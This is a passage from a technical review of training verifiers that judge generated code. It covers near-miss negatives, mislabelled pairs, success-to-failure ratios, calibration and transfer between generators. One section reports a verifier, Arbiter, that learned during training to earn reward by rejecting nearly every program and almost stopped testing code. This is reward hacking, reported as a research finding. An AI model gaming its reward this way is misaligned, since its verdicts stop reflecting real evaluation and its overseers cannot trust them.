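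### What the pairwise loss does with them

The pairwise loss weights each pair by 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the score of the program labelled correct minus the score of the one labelled wrong. Agrawal and colleagues derive that each training step changes the gap in proportion to this weight.

| Pair | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A over D | 5 | 0.007 |
| A over B | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| A over E | −0.5 | 0.62 |
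| B over A (wrong label) | −3 | 0.95 |

The pair of A and B has as much weight as 67 pairs like A and D. The last row assumes that, later in training, the verifier has learned to score A three points above B, and that a faulty test, of the kind majority voting can produce, expects 1 for the input −5. A fails this test and B passes, so the pair enters the data in the wrong order. Although the verifier ranks the two programs correctly, the loss gives this pair the largest weight, more than that of two genuine near-misses or about 140 easy pairs.

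With a few such reversals, the verifier still ranks the correct program first, but by a smaller margin. If a share e of otherwise similar pairs is reversed, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of ln((1 − e)/e), which is 2.9 with 5% reversed and 0.85 with 30%. The order flips only when more than half of the pairs of some kind are reversed, which can happen if test writers keep making the same mistake.

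A pair's weight multiplies the gradient of the difference between its two programs' scores, so how much the verifier learns from the pair depends on both. When the programs share nearly all their text, a change in the network tends to move both scores together, which keeps the gradient small. B may therefore need more training steps than its weight suggests.

### How often verifiers miss them

In Aletheia's evaluation set of near-misses, every wrong program passes between 70% and 90% of its tests. The verifiers had trained only on easy lists, where wrong programs pass at most half of their tests. The table shows how often the verifiers identified the correct program, compared with 32.1% for guessing.

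| Evaluation set and training recipe | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New easy lists, full GRPO | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Near-misses, full GRPO | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Near-misses, short reasoning | 31.2% | 38.6% | 44.2% |
| Near-misses, fixed data (DPO) | 23.4% | 51.2% | 67.6% |
| Near-misses, batch-online GRPO | 39.3% | 52.1% | 67.3% |
| Near-misses, right answers only (RAFT) | 33.7% | 48.8% | 65.2% |

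The largest verifier trained with full GRPO lost 21 points on near-misses, but only about 4 points on programs with misleading comments or other disguises. Its rank correlation, which measures how well it orders a whole list by pass rate, fell from 60 to 31 (out of 100) on near-misses. However, near-misses have such similar pass rates that their order depends partly on which tests exist.

Some of the drop may come from the problems rather than from the programs. The near-miss lists cover 137 problems and the easy lists 456, and a problem enters the near-miss set only if a generator wrote a program that passes 70% to 90% of its tests. On the other hand, the near-miss set leaves out the closest cases. With about 25 tests per problem, a program in that range fails three to seven of them. A program that fails only one, as B does, passes 96% and is excluded.

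Long reasoning made the most difference. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on near-misses rose from 44% with short explanations to 55% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, 62% with up to 8,192 and 67% with up to 16,384. This makes sense for programs like B, where the verifier has to work through an unusual input to find the fault.

The other parts of the full recipe made little difference on near-misses at that size. Training on its own wrong verdicts raised the largest verifier's average score across the four evaluation sets by 13 points, but raised its score on near-misses by less than 2. This may be because those wrong verdicts were all on easy lists, so the verifier learned little from them about subtle bugs. DPO, which needs less compute, did as well as full GRPO.

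Code search models have the same difficulty. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model receives a description and must find matching programs in a large collection. The collection includes programs that two strong generators wrote for the same problem but that failed its tests. All eleven models ranked a failed program above the best correct one in more than 55% of the searches where both kinds reached the top ten.

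That rate is close to chance. If two failed programs and one correct one appear in random order, a failed one comes first two thirds of the time. With two of each, a failed one comes first half the time. The models' similarity scores seem to reflect which problem a program addresses but not whether it works. The models were built for search, and the failed programs may have failed many tests, so the result shows that similarity is a weak guide to correctness, but not how well a trained verifier would do.

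### Bugs that leave the program looking right

To see which mistakes their verifiers miss, Orlanski and colleagues took the 16 programs that a verifier ranked highest out of 128 and picked out those that failed the first test. One contained `int(prefix[-1] / x)` where a correct program had `prefix[-1] // x`. The two expressions agree when the result is positive, but `int` turns −1.5 into −1, while `//` rounds it down to −2.

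On contest problems, 2.9% of all programs used `/` instead of `//`, compared with 3.4% of the verifier's top 16. If the verifier had detected the mistake, it would have been less common in the top 16. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that verifiers miss one-character errors because the rest of the text still looks like a correct program.

The evidence is weaker for some of the other patterns. Compared with correct programs, the over-rated ones were 46 times as likely to contain a loop beginning `while len(x)`, 40 times as likely to do arithmetic on large integers, and 22 times as likely to call `.remove()` inside a loop. The first two patterns aren't bugs in themselves, because `while len(x) > 0` does the same thing as `while x` for a Python list, and Python's integers don't overflow. The real error in those programs may lie elsewhere. Replacing only the suspect characters and rerunning the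 tests would show whether they caused the failure.

These programs get verifier scores close to those of correct programs, and their text is often similar. Their pass rates aren't necessarily close, since they failed the first test.

Orlanski and colleagues also state that the failing programs that tests removed were ranked about 31 places too high on average. This figure is the difference between the average rank of programs with syntax errors (about 97) and that of programs that failed tests (65), where rank 1 is the best. The comparison is misleading because the filters remove very different numbers of programs.

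If a filter removes nearly every program, the average rank of the removed programs will be close to 64.5, the average of all ranks from 1 to 128. On contest problems, ten tests removed at least 90% of programs. Suppose they remove 115 of 128. A perfect verifier would rank the 13 survivors first, so the removed programs would fill ranks 14 to 128 and average 71. The worst possible verifier would rank the removed programs first, and they would average 58. An average of 65 therefore gives almost no information about the verifier's quality. Few programs have syntax errors, so the average rank of those that do can be much higher.

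Averages over several benchmarks allow a fairer test, because the ten tests removed only about half of the programs there. A perfect verifier would have given the removed programs an average rank of roughly 97, and random order would have given 64.5. The verifier with 1.5 billion parameters gave them an average rank of 83, and the one with 500 million gave them 78, which placed them about 13 and 19 ranks too close to the top.

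Best-of-N depends more on the highest-scoring failure than on the average one, and the error was larger for the highest-scoring failure. The bigger verifier placed the top-ranked removed program for each problem at rank 35 on average, while a perfect ranking would have placed it at about 65.

### Choosing pairs by pass rate

Zeng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both train on pairs of programs, but their rules treat near-misses in opposite ways. Zeng and colleagues form a pair only if it meets three conditions:

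- The preferred program passes more than 80% of its tests.
- Its pass rate is more than 40 percentage points above that of the rejected program.
- The rejected program passes at least one test.

Since no pass rate exceeds 100%, the negative must pass less than 60% of its tests. A program that nearly passes is therefore never used as a negative, and it can be used as a positive if it passes more than 80%. With 16 tests, about the average in the data, a program can fail three and still be the positive.

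Zhu and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a program is a negative if it fails any test. On the perfect-square problem, A therefore forms a pair with each of B, C, D and E. Zeng and colleagues' rule gives no pairs, because B and E pass too many tests to be used as negatives, and C and D are excluded for passing none.

The two rules suit different tests. Zeng and colleagues used tests that a language model wrote, and they argue that a small difference in pass rate may not mean one program is better. Their thresholds keep a correct program as a positive example even if it fails one faulty test out of 16. Zhu and colleagues started from DeepCoder, whose problems have tests that an official solution passes, so a single failure is better evidence of a bug.

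To test the choice, Zhu and colleagues trained a second verifier that counted any program with a pass rate above 70% as correct. They used both verifiers to reward a generator in reinforcement learning and to choose the best of eight programs. The figures are the percentage of correct programs.

| Benchmark | Reward, strict | Reward, looser | Best-of-8, strict | Best-of-8, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
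| LiveCodeBench | 24.80 | 24.20 | 41.29 | 40.84 |
| CodeContests | 33.94 | 35.04 | 36.82 | 35.88 |
| MBPP | 75.90 | 71.09 | 80.09 | 79.64 |
| CodeForces | 19.61 | 21.44 | 13.33 | 13.28 |
| Average | 38.56 | 37.94 | 42.88 | 42.41 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the strict rule is better, because programs with high pass rates may still contain errors. The strict rule's averages are higher, but only slightly. In reinforcement learning, its lead comes entirely from MBPP, the collection of short Python tasks. On the other three benchmarks, the looser rule averaged 26.9 and the strict rule 26.1. In best-of-8 selection, the strict rule led on every benchmark, but always by less than one point.

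The experiment also changes two things at once, because the looser rule both removes programs that pass 70% to 99% of their tests from the negatives and adds them to the positives. Training a third verifier without those programs would show whether the strict rule helps because near-misses are useful negatives or only because they are bad positives. The comparison does not test the exact rule of Zeng and colleagues either, since theirs also requires a minimum gap.

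The strict rule allows near-misses into the data but does not select for them. Orlanski and colleagues likewise drew their pairs at random. Since most of a generator's wrong programs fail on many inputs, most random pairs will be easy.

### Choosing pairs by the verifier's own score

Researchers can also use the verifier's scores to decide which pairs are hard. Agrawal and colleagues did this for a verifier that judges single steps in maths solutions. They made hard negatives by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step, such as writing the final root of a quadratic equation before simplifying anything. The later step is relevant and may be true, but it comes too early. This increased their data from 26,000 pairs to about 220,000.

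They then discarded every pair the model ranked in the wrong order, sorted the rest into four groups by gap size, and introduced the harder groups gradually. On a benchmark of reasoning steps, the share of wrong steps that the verifier accepted changed as follows.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
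| The same, from easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Single-step loss, with the added negatives | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, added negatives, easy to hard | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The order of training made little difference on the small set. The added negatives greatly improved results when combined with the pairwise loss, though the verifier also rejected correct steps more often. But the larger set had about ten times as many pairs, so the results don't separate the effect of harder negatives from that of more data.

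Discarding wrongly ranked pairs is the questionable part of this method for code. It would rightly remove the reversed pair of B and A, but also the pair of A and E, where the label is right and the verifier is wrong. Labels for reasoning steps take a lot of work to check, so discarding the doubtful ones may be sensible, but for programs researchers can run more tests instead.

### Why their labels are the least reliable

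A program that fails 19 of 20 tests is almost certainly wrong, but when a program fails only one, the test may be wrong instead. Suppose a generator writes 100 programs for each of ten problems, and each problem has 20 tests. For every problem, 30 programs are correct, 10 fail exactly one test and 60 fail many. If one test in one of the problems has a wrong expected output, the 30 correct programs for that problem now pass 19 tests, and the 10 that failed one test now pass 18. Across all ten problems, 120 programs then pass exactly 19 tests, and 30 of these (25%) are correct, compared with 4% of all 730 failing programs.

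In this example, the faulty problem yields no pairs, so training on pairs would avoid the damage. Faults do harm when they reject some correct programs and accept others, as with a tight time limit or a missing checker, because they produce pairs in which both programs are correct. If the verifier gives both the same score, as it should, the pair has a weight of 0.5, which is more than the weight of A and B. Training then pushes the verifier to separate the two programs by style, since nothing else distinguishes them.

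Weak tests cause the opposite error by letting wrong programs pass as correct. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, describes wrong programs that passed every test in a selected set but failed the official tests on edge cases. Programs like these are the closest to correct of all wrong programs, and they enter a verifier's training data labeled as correct.

Extra tests catch some of the incorrect programs that had passed, which makes those programs useful negatives. They also make the pass rate more precise. In Zhang's study, the MBPP suite has three tests, so a program can pass only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them, and none can score between 70% and 90%. The MBPP+ suite has 105, so a program that fails one test passes 99%. But each new test may be faulty. If one test in 200 is faulty, a suite of three contains a faulty test 1.5% of the time, and a suite of 105 does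 so 41% of the time. Programs that fail only one or two tests in a large suite may therefore be correct and are worth rechecking.

**Removing bad tests.** Zeng and colleagues had a larger model solve each problem and discarded every test that its solution failed. With the cleaned tests, their verifier chose a correct program 2.5 points more often from 16 Llama programs and 1.0 point more often from 16 Qwen programs, averaged over several benchmarks. But if the larger model makes the same mistake as Program B and starts counting from 1, the filter discards the correct test for −5 and keeps the three that B passes. Comparing several independent solutions before discarding a test would reduce this risk.

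The pairs that the verifier ranks the wrong way by a wide margin carry the most weight, and mislabelled pairs tend to collect among them, which makes the mislabelled pairs easy to find. One can train a verifier on half of the data, score the other half, and sort the pairs by how far the program labelled as failing outscores the one labelled as passing. The verifier must not have trained on the pairs it checks, because it may have memorised their labels. For each pair at the top of the list, one can rerun the tests that separate the two programs with a longer time limit, and compare the expected outputs with those of other solutions. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, checking the worst 2% means looking at 1,000 pairs.

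**Mixing in easy failures.** Easy failures are worth including because a verifier in use will mostly score programs that are plainly wrong, and because the labels for such programs are reliable. Zhu and colleagues included them by adding programs written for other problems. Xue and colleagues trained a model to reorder search results, using one easy negative and one hard negative for each positive. The hard negatives included failed programs for the same problem. Of five such models, only this one improved results on all three of their search tasks. But unlike the other four, it was also trained on data of the same kind as the benchmark, and they didn't compare different mixtures, so the result doesn't show that equal shares are best.

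### The comparison that is missing

A brief literature search found no study that compares training the same verifier on near-misses with training it on easy failures. The case for near-misses therefore rests on the arithmetic of the loss, the poor scores of verifiers trained on easy failures, and experiments that also changed something else.

Aletheia already has most of what such a comparison needs. Researchers could draw lists of near-misses and lists of easy failures from the same problems, with the same number of programs in each, and train one verifier on each kind and a third on a mixture. They would test all three on new lists of both kinds. Before training, they would need to check the near-misses with a second, independent set of tests. Otherwise, a poor result could mean either that near-misses make bad training data or that too many of them were mislabeled.

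## When failures far outnumber successes

The generators that most need a verifier supply the fewest correct programs to train it on. Inala and colleagues collected these numbers of programs for CodeRanker:

| Generator | Correct, training | Wrong, training | Wrong per correct | Share correct on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70,000 | 320,000 | 5 | 3.8% |
| GPT-J | 20,000 | 360,000 | 18 | 0.5% |
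| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 10,000 | 370,000 | 37 | 0.14% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 10,000 | 370,000 | 37 | 0.04% |

A verifier that rejected every program would be correct on about 97% of the training programs from GPT-Neo 125M and 99.96% of the programs for the test problems. It would be useless for choosing a program, so accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier when failures are this common.

With strong generators, successes can outnumber failures. The collection behind *SWE-Critix* has about three passing agent runs for every two failing ones. In the test set that Hu and Chong drew from it, 66% of runs passed, so a verifier that approved every run would be 66% accurate. Their verifier did no better than that after its first stage of training, which taught it to imitate written analyses. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 78%.

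### Imbalance between problems

Equal numbers of correct and wrong programs don't guarantee that a verifier learns to evaluate code. Suppose a generator writes 100 programs for an easy problem, of which 90 are correct, and 100 for a hard one, of which 10 are correct. The data contain 100 correct programs and 100 wrong ones. A verifier could score every program for the easy problem 0.9 and every program for the hard problem 0.1 without using the code.

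This verifier's calibration error would be zero. Its AUC, counting ties as half, would be 0.90, because most correct programs belong to the easy problem and most wrong ones to the hard problem. But it gives all the programs for one problem the same score, so using it for best-of-N would be no better than picking at random.

Imbalance over the whole dataset changes how high the scores are, while imbalance between problems lets a verifier score how hard the problem is instead of judging the program. Giving more weight to all correct programs, or removing wrong ones at random, corrects only the overall imbalance. Computing the AUC separately for each problem and averaging the results shows whether a verifier has taken this shortcut. In this example the average would be 0.5. Shum and colleagues pool the runs from all problems to compute the AUCs they report for SWE-RM, so those AUCs may partly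 reflect recognising which problems are hard.

### How the training ratio shifts the scores

The effect of the overall ratio follows from Bayes' rule. Let x be the text of a problem and a program, and p the share of programs that are correct. The odds that the program is correct are

P(correct | x) / P(wrong | x) = [P(x | correct) / P(x | wrong)] × [p / (1 − p)].

The first factor on the right measures how much more typical the text is of correct programs than of wrong ones. Discarding wrong programs at random leaves it unchanged and alters only p. If the share of correct programs is t in training and u in use, taking logarithms gives

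log-odds in use = learned log-odds + log[u / (1 − u)] − log[t / (1 − t)].

Because the correction is the same constant for every program, it can't change their order. A change in the ratio of failures to successes therefore shouldn't affect AUC or best-of-N selection, but the probabilities will be wrong without the correction.

Suppose a verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and wrong programs and then scores the output of a generator that is right 5% of the time. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Adjusting for the generator's success rate multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.95, which gives 9 to 19, a probability of about 0.32. A score of 0.6 becomes a probability of about 0.07, and 0.2 becomes about 0.01. A program needs a score above 0.95 to be more likely right than wrong.

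Training on the original ratio doesn't guarantee correct probabilities either. Of the Codex programs in CodeRanker's training data, 18% were correct, compared with 3.8% on the harder test problems. If a verifier learned the training odds exactly, a test program it scored at 0.5 would have about a 15% chance of being correct.

Precision, the share of approved programs that are correct, changes for the same reason. Hu and Chong's final verifier approves 85% of passing runs and 36% of failing ones, which gives a precision of 82% on their test set. With the same rates and a generator that succeeds 5% of the time, precision would be 11%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that when two verifiers are used to train separate generators through reinforcement learning, a difference in measured precision may come partly from the generators, since one may write more correct programs.

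The derivation assumes that failures are discarded at random and that the verifier has enough data to estimate the first factor well. Keeping only near-misses changes the first factor too, because the verifier then learns how correct programs differ from near-misses instead of from wrong programs in general.

### SWE-RM's ratio experiment

Shum and colleagues ran the most direct test of the training ratio. They collected more than 400,000 coding-agent runs from two Qwen models and one Claude model on four sets of software tasks. They kept about 100,000 runs and dropped every task that no run had solved, because such tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions.

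They then trained verifiers at five ratios of successes to failures, keeping the total number of runs fixed. They stopped at 2:1 because they had too few successes to go further. They tested the verifiers on 500 software issues, using 32 attempts per issue from Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves 51.6% of the issues in one attempt, and 32 from Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0%.

These are the results for ranking, where best-of-32 is the share of issues solved by the attempt with the highest score:

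| Successes to failures | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Best-of-32, Flash | Best-of-32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

Ranking barely depends on the ratio of successes to failures, as expected from the derivation. The best and worst ratios differ by nine issues out of 500 for Flash and twelve for Max, and the best ratio for Max was 1:4. AUC falls slightly from 2:1 to 1:8, perhaps because the verifier has fewer successes to learn from. With the total fixed, the 1:8 set contains only a sixth as many successes as the 2:1 set.

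Calibration changed much more. The derivation can also estimate by how much. Let Δ be the gap between the average score of correct programs and that of wrong ones. A verifier that is calibrated on its training data has an average score of t there, and changing the share of correct programs from t to u moves the average by (u − t)Δ. The average score then differs from the true share u by

|t − u| × (1 − Δ).

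The shift moves every score in the same direction, so this is also the calibration error it causes. The "predicted" columns below use this formula, with Δ from a simple model. In that model, the log-odds of successes and failures follow two overlapping normal curves, placed to give AUCs of 0.79 for Flash and 0.74 for Max.

| Successes to failures | ECE, Flash, measured | ECE, Flash, predicted | ECE, Max, measured | ECE, Max, predicted |
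|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.11 | 0.121 | 0.00 |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.01 | 0.157 | 0.14 |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.14 | 0.371 | 0.28 |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.25 | 0.299 | 0.41 |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.35 | 0.541 | 0.51 |

The predictions match the overall rise and are very close at 1:8. They also explain why calibration at 1:8 is much worse for Max than for Flash. Max succeeds more often, so its success rate is further from the 11% in that training set.

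Shum and colleagues don't explain why calibration is better at 1:4 than at 1:2. They report no repeated training runs for this experiment, and one unusually good or bad run would be enough to produce the difference. The difference appears for both generators, but the same trained verifiers probably scored both, which would make this weaker confirmation than results from separately trained verifiers.

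The result for Flash at 2:1 is also puzzling. Flash succeeds about half the time, so a 1:1 training set should have given the best calibration, but the 1:1 verifier had a calibration error of 0.132 and the 2:1 verifier did better. Verifiers may tend to score successful runs too low on unfamiliar software projects, and the extra successes in the 2:1 training set may offset this. The published figures can't confirm this explanation because calibration error doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. A plot of the 1:1 verifier's scores against success rates would show which.

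Shum and colleagues chose 2:1 for their later experiments, partly because it uses all the available successes and needs few failures. That is reasonable for their generators, but the experiment is weak support for discarding failures in general, because it kept the total fixed and so every added failure replaced a success. CodeRanker's data has a fixed supply of successes and hundreds of thousands of spare failures, and this experiment doesn't test whether adding those failures helps.

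The ratio also complicates the comparison of two SWE-RM prototypes that did equally well at best-of-N but very differently as rewards. The one that worked as a reward was trained at 2:1 and the one that led to collapse at 1:4, but their generators and task collections also differed.

### When guessing "fail" earns the reward

Imbalance does more damage to a verifier that learns from rewards for its verdicts than to a classifier trained with cross-entropy. If 5% of programs are correct, a program with evidence of 9 to 1 in its favour still has only about a 32% chance of being correct. The classifier can give it a score of 0.32, but the verifier must accept or reject it, and rejecting is more likely to be right. A verifier rewarded only for correct verdicts therefore does well by rejecting nearly everything.

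A verifier trained with GRPO can get stuck answering "fail". If every verdict sampled for a correct program is "fail", they all receive the same reward, so training has no signal to correct the mistake.

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) observed such a collapse while developing Arbiter. Unlike the other verifiers discussed so far, Arbiter can run code in a sandbox while it judges a program, but the incentive is the same. Its 20,000 training programs, of which 15% were correct, came from 6,145 contest problems, with at most five per problem. In a trial run that rewarded only the verdict, the training reward rose while accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Arbiter also almost stopped testing the programs, with tool calls falling from 4.9 per attempt to less than one.

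*Critique to Verify* (2025) reports similar behaviour in a maths verifier trained on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed the problem.

Deng and colleagues kept the imbalance and changed the reward. A correct rejection alone now earns only 0.05 out of 1, and the rest depends mostly on producing a valid input that makes the program fail. A correct acceptance earns the full 1, since no single input can prove a program correct. Rejecting every program without evidence would earn about 0.04 on average, and accepting every program would earn 0.15. Blind guessing therefore earns much less than before, though accepting is now a better guess than rejecting.

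They tried to counter this by subtracting 0.5 for accepting a wrong program. On the harder part of their test set, precision rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version, which reached 84.5% accuracy on that part of the test set, up from 65.3% before training.

Hu and Chong had more successes than failures, so they balanced their reinforcement learning data by discarding some successes. They kept all the remaining failures and added successes from each issue in turn until the numbers matched. This covers more issues than random sampling, which would favour issues that agents solve often. A correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so on the balanced data, always giving the same answer earns zero on average.

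### What each remedy discards

Applied to CodeRanker's counts, the common remedies keep very different numbers of failures:

| Remedy | Failures kept, Codex | Failures kept, GPT-Neo 125M |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights, or recalibration after training | 320,000 | 370,000 |
| At most four failures per success | 280,000 | 40,000 |
| Equal numbers | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| Two successes per failure | 35,000 | 5,000 |

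Inala and colleagues used class weights, which multiply the loss on the rarer classes. To balance the GPT-Neo 125M data with only two classes, each correct program has to count 37 times as much as a wrong one. This method keeps every failure, but it gives false passes the same extra weight. In the earlier example of a weak generator, 19 of the 69 passing programs were wrong. Balancing the classes there would give each pass a weight of about 13, so those 19 errors would count as much as roughly 250 correctly labelled failures. Class weights also shift the log-odds just as resampling does, so the scores still need correcting.

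Equal sampling is simpler and produces a dataset that takes less compute to train on. *R2E-Gym* built its verifier's training data by combining runs from an older Claude model with runs from its own trained agent, then filtering them to equal numbers of successes and failures, 5,700 runs in all. This method discards about half of the failures when the generator succeeds a third of the time, but it would discard 97% of the failures from GPT-Neo 125M, and rare kinds of mistake might disappear from the data.

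One compromise is to cap the number of failures. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that explores a software project and compares a proposed change with a reference solution. They allowed at most four failures per success and credited the recipe to Shum and colleagues. But SWE-RM recommended two successes per failure, and one success per four failures was among its settings with poor calibration. Dockerless may have avoided this problem, since four was only the maximum and the final ratio of failures to successes could be lower. Its evaluation doesn't show whether it did, because it reports AUC on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures and doesn't report calibration error. The AUC was 0.81 on issues from the benchmark that SWE-RM also used.

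Some evidence suggests that a moderate imbalance needs no remedy if the only aim is to rank programs. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a verifier trained on 5,000 successful runs and 13,000 failed ones. When it chose among 16 attempts by the project's own agent, the chosen attempts solved 49.6% of issues, compared with 47.0% for the R2E-Gym verifier, which is nearly twice as large and was trained on balanced data. A ratio of 2.6 failures per success therefore didn't prevent good selection, though the higher score can't be credited to the imbalance, because the SWE-Lego verifier also had more training data, and that data resembled the runs it was judging.

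Pairwise losses stop a verifier from scoring programs by how difficult their problem is, but none of these remedies does. In the derivation, a problem's success rate adds the same constant to the log-odds of all its programs, and the constant cancels when the loss subtracts one score from another. *CoVerRL* (2026), which trains a generator and verifier together on reasoning problems without labels, makes the related argument that balancing positive and negative examples in single-answer training amounts to an implicit form of preference learning.

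Pairing correct programs with wrong ones leaves out every failure on a problem with no correct program. In the contest data of Orlanski and colleagues, 64% of problems had no passing program, and these problems accounted for about 72% of all failures. The remaining problems yield uneven numbers of pairs. A problem with 50 correct and 50 wrong programs yields 2,500 pairs, while one with a single correct program and 99 wrong ones yields 99. Orlanski and colleagues limit each problem to six pairs, which evens this out but keeps at most about 2% of the failures in the training data.

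The limit may be less wasteful than it looks from those figures, because many failures on one problem repeat the same mistake. Raising the limit and choosing varied failures would probably use the data better. Drawing new pairs on each pass through the data would also use more of the failures without giving any problem extra weight.

### Recalibrating after training

Recalibration discards no data and can follow any of the other remedies. It requires a sample of programs labeled by execution, drawn from the same generator and kind of problem that the verifier will be used on. The simplest version adds the same constant to every log-odds score, chosen so that the average corrected probability equals the observed share of correct programs. If 50 of 1,000 sampled programs are correct, the estimate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The programs should come from many different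 problems, because 100 attempts at one problem provide little information about the success rate on others.

Multiplying the log-odds by a second number before adding the constant can also correct scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough. This matters for pairwise verifiers, whose scores can keep spreading apart during training. Neither adjustment changes the order of the programs as long as the multiplier is positive.

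The simple model above implies that one constant would remove most of the calibration error in SWE-RM's 1:8 verifier. Shum and colleagues don't report trying this. If it worked, there would be little need to discard failures to improve calibration, and the choice of ratio would depend only on ranking and computing time.

A single constant corrects the average over all problems, but the estimates for individual problems can remain far off. Suppose a verifier trained on balanced pairs from each problem gives a program 9 to 1 odds of being correct. If the generator solves that problem half the time, the program has a 90% chance of being correct. If the generator solves it 1% of the time, the chance is about 8%. Deciding whether to accept the program therefore requires an estimate of how hard the problem is. A verifier trained on single programs can estimate this difficulty because it also learns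 from problems that the generator never solved.

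## Whether the verifier works on programs from a stronger generator

Developers replace generators often, so a verifier trained on one generator's failures soon has to judge programs from a better one. Its results can then change for several reasons. The better generator's mistakes may be harder for any verifier to spot. They may also differ from the mistakes in the training data, in which case a verifier trained on the new generator's failures would do better. The new generator also writes more correct programs, so even a poor verifier is more likely to pick a correct one. Most published tests measure these effects together, so their results seem to disagree.

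### What changes when the generator improves

The data that Inala and colleagues collected for CodeRanker show how failures change. Their four generators attempted the same 5,000 APPS test problems, with these results:

| Generator | Share of programs correct | Share of wrong programs that crash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.04% | 71% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.14% | 65% |
| GPT-J | 0.5% | 55% |
| Codex | 3.8% | 42% |

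The better generators fail less often, but a larger share of their failures are programs that run and give a wrong answer, which CodeRanker handles worst. On the same problems, it raised the share of chosen Codex programs that ran without crashing from 59.6% to 73.4%, but raised the share that were correct only from 3.8% to 4.5%.

The trend is clear only on new problems. On the APPS training problems, crashes made up 42% of GPT-J's failures and 44% of Codex's, although Codex is much stronger. This may be because GPT-J had trained on solutions to those problems, while Codex had only an example in its prompt.

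### Stronger generators' mistakes are harder to spot

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how well verifiers catch wrong answers of any kind as the generator improves. They used 15 language models, each as both generator and verifier, on 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning about text, none of which asked for code. The verifiers were ordinary models prompted to reason and then give a verdict, with no training for the task.

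Each generator wrote 64 answers per problem, and each verifier judged eight of them, half correct and half wrong where possible. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues calculated rejection rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once.

Verifiers rejected a far smaller share of wrong answers when the answers came from stronger generators. On maths problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly every verifier. Verifiers were slightly better at recognising correct answers from stronger generators.

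Zhou and colleagues think that stronger generators make more coherent mistakes. A weak model's answer often contradicts itself, which makes the error easier for the verifier to detect. A strong model's answer may miss a case early on but stay consistent from there, so every later step looks right. They had a separate model check the answers for surface errors such as contradictions, and it found fewer in answers from stronger generators. Program B, which is correct except for its starting value, is a small example in code.

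Other causes could have contributed to the drop from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer and may share blind spots, whereas Llama comes from another. The grader may also have rejected some of the strong generator's correct answers, since fail labels are least reliable for generators that rarely fail. But if the verifier rejects about 5% of correct answers, grader errors could explain the whole drop only if roughly 80% of the strong generator's answers marked wrong were actually correct.

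The same thing may happen in code. In Zhang's audit of leaky test suites, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was much worse at spotting its own false passes than at spotting those of small models. But that comparison changes both the strength of the generator and whether the verifier is judging its own work.

Verifiers can also reject a strong generator's correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems the verifier's own solution is more often wrong, so it rejects correct answers. In the hard group, 39% of these mistaken rejections contained an error in the verifier's own solution. A stronger generator solves more of the problems that the verifier can't. The high acceptance rates above leave out most of those problems, because Zhou and colleagues calculated the rates only on problems that every generator solved at least once.

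### Training on a weaker generator's failures

Zhou and colleagues didn't train their verifiers on data from any generator, so their results don't measure transfer between generators. Inala and colleagues tested transfer by training a separate ranker on each generator's programs and using it to rank programs from all four generators. They also trained one ranker on all the data and another on a random quarter of each dataset, which made its training set about as large as a single generator's.

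Rankers did best on programs from the generator that had supplied their training data, and generally worst when that generator differed greatly in size from the one whose programs they ranked. The table shows the results for choosing one of 100 Codex programs for each of the 600 validation problems.

| Source of the ranker's training data | Chosen program is correct | Chosen program runs without crashing |
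|---|---|---|
| No ranker | 26.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 27.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 26.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-J | 28.3% | 83.6% |
| Codex | 39.6% | 87.0% |
| A quarter of each | 39.1% | 88.1% |
| All four in full | 42.3% | 91.0% |

Training on the weaker generators' programs taught the rankers to avoid crashes in Codex's programs, and gave at least 70% of the improvement that training on Codex's own data gave. But the rankers learned almost nothing about which programs were correct among those that ran without crashing. About a third of the ones they chose were correct, compared with 37% when picking at random. Errors that cause crashes, such as undefined names, look much the same across generators, while wrong logic seems to depend more on the generator.

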